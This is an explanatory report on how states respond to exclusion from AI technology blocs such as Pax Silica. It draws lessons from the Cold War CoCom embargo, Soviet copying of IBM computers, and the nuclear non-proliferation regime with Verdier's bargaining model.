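# How states respond to exclusion from an AI technology bloc

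## Technology blocs and the choices open to states outside them

A technology bloc is a group of states that share a strategic technology, or the inputs to it, and restrict outsiders' access. In late 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) has two groupings of roughly this kind. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains that began in December 2025 and had 26 signatories eleven months later, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Many governments would like the benefits of both. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks, according to ABC News's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).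 The US State Department has warned, however, that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it takes a substantive part in a competing project. States also stood outside technology blocs during the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc and in the nuclear trade, and their responses ranged from patient petitioning to building a nuclear weapon.

### What a bloc can withhold

Exclusion means the denial, in whole or in part, of the goods, the knowledge or the decision-making rights that bloc members have.

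Governments usually restrict the sale of goods such as chips, machine tools and reactor fuel through export controls. These are legal rules that forbid selling listed items to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. Many of the listed items are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. An exporter checks its product against the government's list and, for some destinations, applies for a licence, naming the end user and the intended use. Officials then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a signed undertaking from the buyer.

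Knowledge covers designs, software, training and the experience of skilled people. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica defined sensitive technologies to include software and knowledge as well as materials and components (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). Knowledge is harder to contain than goods. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that policy can ring-fence hardware supply chains but that the software layer is porous. Open-weight AI models are the clearest case, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run them.

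A state can also have all the goods it wants but no say over which items go on the control list, who counts as trustworthy, or what technical standards apply. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe Britain and Germany this way in The Korea Times article *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*. Neither has a powerful frontier model of its own, so its access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

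The remedy for exclusion depends on whether a state lacks goods, knowledge or a say over rules. A state short of goods can look for another seller or learn to make them. Knowledge is almost impossible to take back once a state has acquired it. A state can gain a say over rules only by joining the group that writes them or by founding another.

Total exclusion is rare. More often a bloc sorts outsiders into tiers, so that some countries buy freely, others need a licence for each shipment or may buy only the previous generation, and a few get nothing. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the whole range of AI technology, but they can trust some countries more than others. The grouping's implicit target is China, yet Canada and Mexico, the two neighbours of the United States, were also outside it after its second summit in June 2026,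 as Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Tiers give the bloc leverage because a state with partial access can hope for more and fear getting less, while a state under total embargo has little left to lose and therefore little reason to comply.

### Six responses

The easiest course is often to comply with the bloc's demands or bargain for admission. The United Arab Emirates joined by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes as an effort against unauthorised transfer or misuse. A state that makes such a bargain gives up some control over its own trade and sometimes faces trouble at home. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against plans for a Pax Silica technology hub about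 the size of 3,000 football fields. Bargaining works best for a state that the bloc was not formed to counter and that has something the members need, as Kazakhstan does with its minerals and cheap electricity.

Evasion means obtaining denied technology through middlemen, front companies, rental or copying. A buyer who cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in a foreign data centre, a route that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026, according to The Standard. American officials and companies also accuse China of large-scale distillation, which means copying a model's capabilities from its answers. The Chinese government denies the accusation. Evaders pay a mark-up, go without maintenance and may lose their supply suddenly, and officials who discover a route tend to tighten the rules for everyone. Evasion works well for small, valuable or easily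 copied things with many sellers, but very badly for machines that need their maker's engineers on site.

Independent capability building means developing at home a technology that foreigners have denied or might deny. It is slow and expensive, and for years the product is usually worse than what is sold abroad. A large home market, trained scientists and a firm belief that the denial will last all favour it. States that have not been excluded also take this route. France has good relations with the United States but still backs its own AI developer, Mistral. The Korea Times reports that Mistral's October 2026 model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. Few states can go that far. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies suspects that only the United States and China can build the very largest models, which would leave everyone else with partial substitutes.

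Retaliation requires a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs something close to a monopoly, not just market leadership. His examples are the dollar, which is on one side of nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, the American company Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China, which refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. By this test, China's power to retaliate varies from one mineral to the next. It is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard, but its average share is about 70 percent, which leaves customers some room to go elsewhere. Retaliation also becomes less effective with use, because every cut-off gives those affected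 a reason to pay for a second source.

A counter-coalition is a grouping formed by or around excluded states to offset the bloc's advantage. Its members can pool resources and write their own rules. Iran, which is under heavy sanctions, joined the World AI Cooperation Organization in August 2026, and at the first summit an Iranian official called for non-discriminatory access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. That request also points to a weakness of counter-coalitions, since states that lack a technology do not acquire it just by joining together. They need a leader that already has much of what the bloc withholds and is willing to spend resources to attract followers.

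States can also hedge by keeping ties with two rival blocs so that they depend on neither. The Saudi company Humain built a platform on an open Chinese model while Saudi Arabia kept a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Members of a bloc hedge too. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, the Australian government agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety. A state that hedges has to pay for duplicate systems, and both blocs distrust it. It can continue as long as both want its business and neither forces it to choose. A non-binding political declaration such as Pax Silica makes this easier than a treaty would.

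### Why a defensive step can provoke a response

Members of a bloc normally describe their controls as protection, but outsiders may respond as if to an attack, and both can be sincere. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the standard account of how this happens. The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, which gives them reason to respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended.

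Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up in the same position. The officer concluded that Britain should build. He left out a fourth possibility, that neither side would build, which would have given the same balance without the expense.

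The severity of the security dilemma depends on how two states rank the possible outcomes when each can either build or hold back. In a Stag Hunt, each state prefers mutual restraint and builds only because it does not trust the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each most prefers to build while the other holds back, so building is the better choice whatever the other does, unless the two expect to face each other repeatedly. In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to hold back alone. Jervis considers fear of that outcome the main driver of the dilemma, and states that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

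Two further conditions concern the weapons. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, a state might need only five units of arms to restore its safety after a rival adds ten. The rival then needs only two and a half in reply, and the buildup tapers off. If attack has the advantage, each reply has to be larger than the move before it, and the buildup continues. The second condition is whether defensive measures look different from offensive ones. With dual-use technology they often do not, since the same chips can serve a hospital or a missile programme. An outsider that builds its own chips therefore cannot show that they are only for civilian use, nor can a bloc show that it withholds chips only to limit military programmes.

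The security dilemma explains conflict only between states that would be content with the status quo. Interwar Germany was not content with it, and Jervis observes that the relaxed military posture of Britain and France did not change that. If an excluded state was bent on expansion from the start, we can learn little from its arms programme about the effect of exclusion.

Balance-of-threat theory helps explain whom an outsider turns to for help. The political scientist Stephen Walt proposed that states ally against the state that most threatens them, which need not be the strongest. Threat depends on power, distance, offensive capability and perceived intentions. After 1945 the governments of Western Europe allied with the United States, the stronger of the two superpowers, because the Soviet army was close by and they feared Soviet intentions. The rival hypothesis, bandwagoning, is that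 states ally with the stronger side. For technology blocs, perceived intentions are the factor to watch. An outsider that attributes its exclusion to commercial selfishness will probably complain and apply again, while one that sees it as an attempt to keep it weak has reason to look for allies.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The idea comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Global networks of money, data and parts tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies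 can do both through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers, provided they agree.

A state needs more than a central position in a network to shut others out. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States can gather intelligence from the internet but lacked the domestic institutions to order companies to shut other countries out of it. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because they have so many sellers that no single point controls the trade.

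Farrell and Newman also expected that states under pressure, or afraid of it, might withdraw from the network, turn it against its owner or build ways around it. In 2014, after Western governments had threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, President Vladimir Putin said that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems. Farrell and Newman thought the greater danger to American power lay with the United States' allies, which control key hubs themselves or could credibly build substitutes. By their argument, alienating allies is also the greater danger for a technology bloc.

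### Five questions for every case

The Soviet Union in 1949 and Kazakhstan in 2026 have little in common. Five questions make such cases comparable:

1. What did the bloc withhold: goods, knowledge or a say over the rules?
2. How completely did it withhold it?
3. Was the outsider already a rival?
4. What did the outsider do?
5. What would it have done anyway?

Assessments of how an excluded state responded should separate effort from results. After an embargo, a government can triple its spending on a technology and still end up with less of it than free trade would have brought. The same embargo can therefore look like a provocation to someone who considers only spending, or a success to someone who considers only output.

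The last question is the hardest because the effect of exclusion must be measured against what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. In 2018, the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers. Farrell and Newman write that the decision "appears to have precipitated" a major rethink in China about dependence on foreign chips. Their caution is right, because the Chinese government had already set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014. The ban did not start the policy, though it may have sped it up or changed its purpose.

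Rivalry makes it even harder to tell whether exclusion leads states to arm. Blocs mostly exclude states that their members already fear, and many of those states would have armed anyway. Many excluded states would therefore arm even if exclusion had no effect.

Researchers can use three methods to judge whether an embargo led a state to develop its own technology, though none is conclusive. They can check whether the programme began before the embargo, but a state that expects an embargo may start early, so an earlier start does not rule out the embargo as a cause. They can compare the excluded state with a similar state that kept its access, if one exists. They can also compare embargoed technologies with those still on sale to the same country. This holds the country's politics and wealth constant, but if the government moves engineers from the unrestricted technologies to the embargoed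 ones, the comparison will overstate how much the embargo stimulated development.

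## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

The United States and its allies limited sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), the main technology bloc of the Cold War. The Soviet Union was already a rival and had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four months before CoCom started work, so the embargo cannot explain why the Soviet nuclear programme began. Computing is a better case for studying the effects of exclusion, because the Soviet computer industry grew up almost entirely under the embargo and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) watched it closely.

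### How CoCom worked

American, British and French officials worked out the plan in secret, and the committee, known as CoCom, opened in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By the end it had 17: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty and possibly no founding document. Members most likely made a gentlemen's agreement to follow licensing rules they had all accepted, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. CoCom's decisions were not legally binding, and each government enforced the rules through its own export licences. West German officials thought that CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because some governments, notably the French, would not acknowledge it in public.

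The committee kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. It had three grades. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without the committee's permission. They could sell List II goods up to a set quantity and List III goods freely, but for List III they had to monitor how the buyer used the goods and report the sale. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. In 1976 it was 149.

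A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week and blocked few, although one objection was enough to block a sale. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. American firms were also the largest source of requests, probably because they made the computers that Soviet buyers wanted. A government could override a refusal by invoking its national interest, but a State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years.

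At first the United States had strong leverage over its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, unless the president found that ending it would harm American security. No president ever cut off aid under the act. The threat may have led some allies to comply, but American officials avoided carrying it out and treated CoCom-approved exceptions as grounds for a waiver. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat was much weaker.

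### Britain breaks ranks over China

During the Korean War the allies set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, with a longer embargo list than the one for the Soviet Union. The gap between the two lists, known as the China differential, widened in 1954 when members shortened the Soviet list and left the Chinese one in place.

China turned to the Soviet bloc, whose share of Chinese trade rose from a quarter in 1950 to three-quarters in 1953, according to a 1950s analysis that the New Statesman (2026) republished. The embargo probably explains only part of this change, since Mao Zedong had announced in June 1949 that China would lean to the Soviet side. The Chinese government also pressured ChinCom's members. It withheld coal and iron ore from Japan and bought rubber at higher prices in markets outside ChinCom's control, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of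 Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957). China could already get most embargoed goods by transshipment, so the extra controls on China mainly made them more expensive.

In December 1955 the British government proposed to take goods off the China list on its own. US Secretary of State Dulles warned that this would bring "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Britain held back, but the allies increasingly used exceptions. By the State Department's count, the value of embargoed goods proposed for shipment to China rose from $3 million in 1954 to over $79 million in 1956 (Kalijarvi, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, 1957). By April 1957 more than 100 British members of parliament, from both sides of the House, had backed a motion deploring the damage to exports (Caccia,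 *Letter From the British Ambassador*).

In May 1957 the United States offered to lift controls on many exports to China if the other members of ChinCom, the committee that coordinated Western controls on that trade, would tighten the rest. It later accepted a compromise that most members supported, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). He expected most other members to follow, and ChinCom soon stopped operating separately.

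CoCom survived. President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw little advantage in keeping stricter export controls on China than on the Soviet bloc, and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to thank him for calming the matter (*Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). The United States kept its own total embargo on China. The episode showed the limits of the unanimity rule. Any member could veto an exception, but the others could not force a member to keep enforcing a control it no longer believed in. China's gain was modest. The CIA estimated it at $35 million a year in lower prices and transport costs, and thought it could be larger if the United States also relaxed its controls.

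### The decision to copy IBM

In the mid-1960s Soviet factories made many computer models that could not run one another's programs. Users modified their machines so freely that two computers of the same model might differ. In 1964 the American company IBM had announced the System/360, a family of large and small computers that all ran the same software. Soviet planners wanted something similar, and the economic plan for 1966 called for a pilot project named Ryad, meaning "row" or "series".

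V. K. Levin, who led the project, describes the choices in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*. In January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn concluded that engineers should reproduce a foreign prototype exactly, so that its software would run on the copy. Levin's team completed a design based on IBM's System/360 that summer. Officials went on arguing until the end of 1969 about whether to follow a British or German maker instead. They looked into buying licences from ICL and Siemens but did not get the foreign currency in time. Another advantage of IBM's designs was that engineers already had good documentation for them, including translated manuals sold in ordinary Soviet bookshops.

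The main argument for copying IBM was that its software already existed. According to Levin, nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write original operating systems and databases on the scale required. Some officials may have settled on IBM much earlier. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, dated a leak of the decision to about 1964.

The Soviet government then enlisted its partners in Comecon, the economic organisation of the Soviet bloc. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed in late 1968 to develop Ryad jointly, and a commission to coordinate the work followed in 1969. Romania and Cuba joined in 1973. The members of this industrial counter-coalition divided the work. East Germany, for example, developed the ES-1040, while the Soviet Union kept the two largest models for itself. The partners joined reluctantly, according to the CIA's *Soviet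 RYAD Computer Program* (1973). They had computer plans of their own, and all except East Germany held licences to make Western-style machines that were incompatible with Ryad, so joining meant putting aside some of the Western technology they already had.

Serial production of the Ryad computers began in 1972, about three years late. A Soviet planning official had spoken of building 12,000 to 15,000 third-generation computers (those with integrated circuits) in 1971–75. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimates that the Soviet Union and its partners built about 1,700 Ryads, mostly small ones. Poland, supposed to be a major producer, had completed only one prototype. East Germany did best. Its engineers took an IBM machine apart, measured the pieces and spent at least 7,000 man-years developing a production prototype, but the resulting ES-1040 was reliable.

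Copying IBM's computers saved less time than the Soviet bloc's planners had hoped. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). The circuits in the bloc's Ryad computers ran at different speeds from IBM's, so IBM's lowest-level code was practically useless on them. The system commands were still in English, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

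Estimates of the lag depend on what is compared. In 1977 the CIA put Soviet computer technology roughly 10 years behind the West. In 1980 it estimated that general-purpose computers had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, which fits the interval between IBM's first System/360s and the first Ryads. It expected the gap to grow to about 15 years by the late 1980s, when the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

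### Smuggling and organised espionage

Ryad's designers needed IBM machines to study. Western governments approved the sale of some System/360s to Eastern Europe, and Soviet agents secretly obtained others in the mid to late 1960s. One reportedly came through Poland in a large number of suitcases. Soviet interest later shifted to smaller, powerful machines. In 1983 smugglers tried to bring in a VAX-11/782, a $1 million to $2 million computer made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. They exported it to South Africa and sent the parts on through West Germany and Sweden, where customs officers intercepted them. The US secretary of defense put the computer on public display. In 1988 another ring tried to smuggle in a VAX 8800 and failed.

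The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission planned much of this collection. It gathered ministries' requests for particular Western documents and equipment, then assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other organisations. By the early 1980s these organisations had thousands of collectors in the West, who bought through dummy companies and rerouted goods through countries with looser controls. In 1982 the CIA estimated that about 70 percent of the militarily useful Western technology reaching the Soviet Union came through the intelligence services. From 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about the system, and Western governments expelled many of the officers involved.

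The CIA judged that IBM's technical information, both public and proprietary, helped the Ryad designers more than the stolen computers did. A stolen computer could show engineers what to build but not how to manufacture thousands of reliable chips, so the Soviet Union also sought production machinery. It obtained equipment for most of the steps in making integrated circuits, some of it legally.

### The embargo or central planning

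One explanation for why the Soviet bloc stayed so far behind is that the embargo worked. A competing explanation is that central planning and the decision to copy Western technology would have held the bloc back even if the West had sold it everything.

The case that the embargo worked is strongest for chips. To make 3,000 small Ryad computers a year, the Soviet Union would have needed 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. In 1972 it produced an estimated 30 to 40 million for all purposes, and the shortage of good ones was a major cause of delay. According to the CIA, CoCom had hindered Soviet purchases of chip-making technology, and as of 1973 the Soviet Union had failed to buy a complete factory. The US government also refused a licence for two plants, worth nearly $50 million, to make magnetic tape and disc packs. East Germany's success also suggests that access to Western technology mattered,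 since its engineers had unusually good access to West German technology. But they were also more skilled than most of their partners, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access.

Many of the other failures had little to do with foreign supply. The CIA mainly blamed a lack of effective direction and coordination. Institutes and ministries duplicated one another's research. Soviet manufacturers left customers to write much of their own software, and universities trained programmers without any Ryad computers to practise on. The army had first choice of the better chips. The programme had these problems despite its large workforce. By Soviet figures, it employed 300,000 people across the bloc, compared with about 172,000 in the entire American computer industry in 1972.

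A country that copies a rival's designs will always be behind by at least the years it takes to reproduce them. Soviet engineers could do better when they worked from their own designs. The BESM-6, which passed its state tests in 1967, performed an addition in 1.1 microseconds, compared with 1.3 for the IBM 360/65, although it had much less memory. But Soviet industry could not make such machines in large numbers and supply them with good software, so choosing to copy was less foolish than it can look in hindsight.

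The embargo did not force the Soviet Union to choose IBM as its model. RCA in the United States, ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany all built computers similar to IBM's. CoCom's controls covered their machines too, so the embargo gave little reason to prefer one maker to another. The embargo may have had more influence on the decision to pirate designs rather than license them, but Levin also mentions the shortage of currency and the political quarrels of the time.

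The 1970s offer the best test of whether the embargo caused the Soviet lag in computing, because the allies relaxed their controls in that decade. The CIA attributed the relaxation to growing Soviet production, new suppliers outside CoCom and the members' own wish to trade. The value of the computer exports that CoCom approved as exceptions rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, according to figures collected by the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1975 the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers worth about $5 million each, according to Time. Yet the CIA expected the lag to double, when it should have begun to shrink if the embargo had been its main cause. This is not conclusive, because the allies still restricted chip-making plant and American computing was advancing quickly. But together with the failures in software, training and coordination,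 it suggests that planning contributed more to the lag than the embargo did, and that the embargo weakened an already weak industry, chiefly by limiting its supply of chips.

### The pipeline, the propellers and the allies

The embargo harmed its members politically mainly by causing friction among them. American law applied to American parts even abroad, so a French company that used them needed a US licence to sell its own product to Moscow. The United States was also the slowest member to decide on requests, and some allies suspected it of holding up their sales to help American firms. In 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. A French firm won the contract, and Carter reversed his decision the following year. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions,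 as the National Academies recount in a history of the period, but that agreement did not cover Soviet gas.

West European companies had contracted to supply compressors and turbines for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to their own countries. American officials feared the pipeline would make Western Europe dependent on Soviet energy and earn Moscow hard currency. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made equipment under American licences.

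The British, French, West German and Italian governments rejected American jurisdiction over companies in their countries. Britain and France ordered firms to honour their contracts, and the United States penalised firms that did. The Europeans pointed out that Reagan had lifted the embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so the new sanctions seemed to fall mostly on them. Reagan withdrew the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline. As with China in 1957, the United States could not impose a stricter embargo than its main allies would accept, although this time it had also penalised their companies.

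The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair began with sales that both the Japanese and Norwegian governments treated as illegal. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines for making ship propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the controllers. Four of the machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which helps to shape the complex curves of a quiet propeller. The sellers described the machines on the export application as a simpler type that CoCom allowed, and Japanese officials did not notice the false description. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale later exposed the sale.

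The Pentagon concluded in 1987 that the machines had helped make Soviet submarines much quieter. Duncan Hunter, a member of Congress, said the machines had halved the distance at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines, costing $30 billion, to make up the loss.

There are good reasons to doubt that the sale had so large an effect. Norwegian police found that other companies' machines with Kongsberg controllers had been going to the Soviet Union since 1974. They included French machines with four or five axes, some of which went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad for propeller work in 1975–76, years before Toshiba's machines arrived there. The Soviet navy had also begun to introduce quieter submarines by the late 1970s. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union from the late 1960s, had helped it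 learn how easily the US Navy could track its boats, which gave it another reason to reduce their noise. Propellers are also only one source of a submarine's noise. Toshiba's machines may well have helped, but nobody has shown publicly how much of the improvement came from them.

The political damage is easier to establish. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers for the cameras, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Japan tightened its export law. The bloc had no enforcement body of its own and could discipline a member's companies only through the two means used here, that member's courts and another member's sanctions.

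After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members no longer agreed on whom to exclude, and they dissolved the committee in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia. It has no target country, and members follow its control lists voluntarily, as Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination*. Such a varied group has difficulty agreeing, which is one reason the United States has instead coordinated its recent controls on chip-making technology for China with a few close allies.

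## The nuclear non-proliferation regime and the states that stayed outside

The nuclear non-proliferation regime depends on the consent of the states it restricts, unlike CoCom's embargo on the Soviet Union. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. The treaty had 191 parties in May 2026, according to Lederer's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, North Korea joined and later left, and all four now have nuclear weapons.

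### The bargain

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not hand them over or help others make them. All other members give up the right to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from civil reactors to bombs. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and calls for cooperation in providing it, and Article VI commits the members to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

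Exclusion under the treaty is therefore partial. A member gives up the bomb but can still buy reactors, fuel and training. The most sensitive civil plants can also make material for bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for weapons, and a plant that reprocesses spent fuel yields plutonium. Even so, Nicholas Miller's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire the bomb. Such a programme improves a state's technical ability, but it also makes the state easier to spy on and to pressure.

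According to Scheinman (2021), the superpowers added the promise of disarmament only because the non-nuclear states insisted on something to balance their own pledge. The United States and Russia have since dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but in January 2025 they still held about 90 percent of the world's 12,241, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

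Many governments, notably India, called this order discriminatory. A state's rights depend on whether it tested a bomb before a certain date. States without weapons must accept inspections that the five recognized nuclear powers need not, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The complaint has persisted, and in May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The United States wanted the final document to fault Iran. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

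That September, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for Iran to leave the treaty. They complained of "structural discrimination" and said Iran had received neither the civil benefits nor the security that membership was supposed to bring (Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). By late November, withdrawal bills were before parliament, which was waiting for a decision from the country's leaders, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Iran's own breaches of its obligations helped bring it to this point, but other non-nuclear states will notice if a country that accepted inspections is attacked.

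### The suppliers form a cartel, and fall out

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, surprised the main nuclear exporters and drew attention to a gap in the treaty that gave non-members an advantage. A supplier could sell to a non-member that agreed to inspections of only the plant or material sold, while a member had to open all its nuclear activities to inspection.

The exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) lists its original members as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. They drew up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment whose export they would regulate, so that a buyer refused by one supplier could not go to the next. The two superpowers, which had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, also began to demand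 inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, whether or not it had signed the treaty. Many developing countries saw this as a second exclusion, because they had signed a treaty that promised them civil technology and a closed group of sellers was now deciding which parts of it they could have.

The group soon split over commercial interests. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium supply and wanted strict rules. France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for other countries. The suppliers did not meet for 13 years and did not update the trigger list as the technology advanced. Inspections also stayed weak. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme that employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from Western inspectors for nearly a decade. Its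 discovery after the Gulf War of 1991 persuaded France and Germany to side with the United States again. The suppliers then placed export controls on thousands of items, and the IAEA gained stronger powers of inspection.

### Verdier's model of threats and bribes

Verdier's article offers a formal account of who joins such a regime and who stays out. The world in his model consists of many pairs of rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina, and each state in a pair decides whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them costs *c*. A state that is alone in having them gains influence worth *z*, and its rival loses the same amount, so *z* measures how intense the rivalry is. If *z* is 6 and *c* is 2, a state's own payoffs are these:

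| | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 0 | −6 |
| **State arms** | 4 | −2 |

A state gains 4 by arming, whether its rival arms (−2 instead of −6) or not (4 instead of 0). In general, the gain from arming is *z* − *c*. Both states therefore arm and get −2 each, although each would have got 0 if neither had armed. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Jervis described.

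The superpowers can change the calculation. They offer a benefit *a* to any state that joins the treaty and threaten a sanction *d* against any that does not. A state joins if the two together at least match what it would gain by arming:

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

With a sanction of 1, the state in the table will join for a benefit of 3.

The superpowers must also stop members from cheating. Suppose that a cheat escapes detection with probability *q* and keeps the benefit, and otherwise loses the benefit and suffers a penalty *s*. Members comply if

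*a* ≥ (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *s*

In this example, the penalty must be at least 5 if inspectors miss half of all cheats, but a penalty of 2 is enough if they miss only a fifth. Poorer inspection therefore requires larger bribes or harsher punishment.

In an example with three pairs of rivals, each state's abstention is worth 6 to the superpowers. Building weapons still costs 2, and the sanction for staying out is still 1.

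| Intensity of rivalry (*z*) | Gain from arming | Benefit needed to join | Cheapest course for the superpowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Treaty alone |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | Treaty plus a private deal worth 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 9 | Leave out and sanction |

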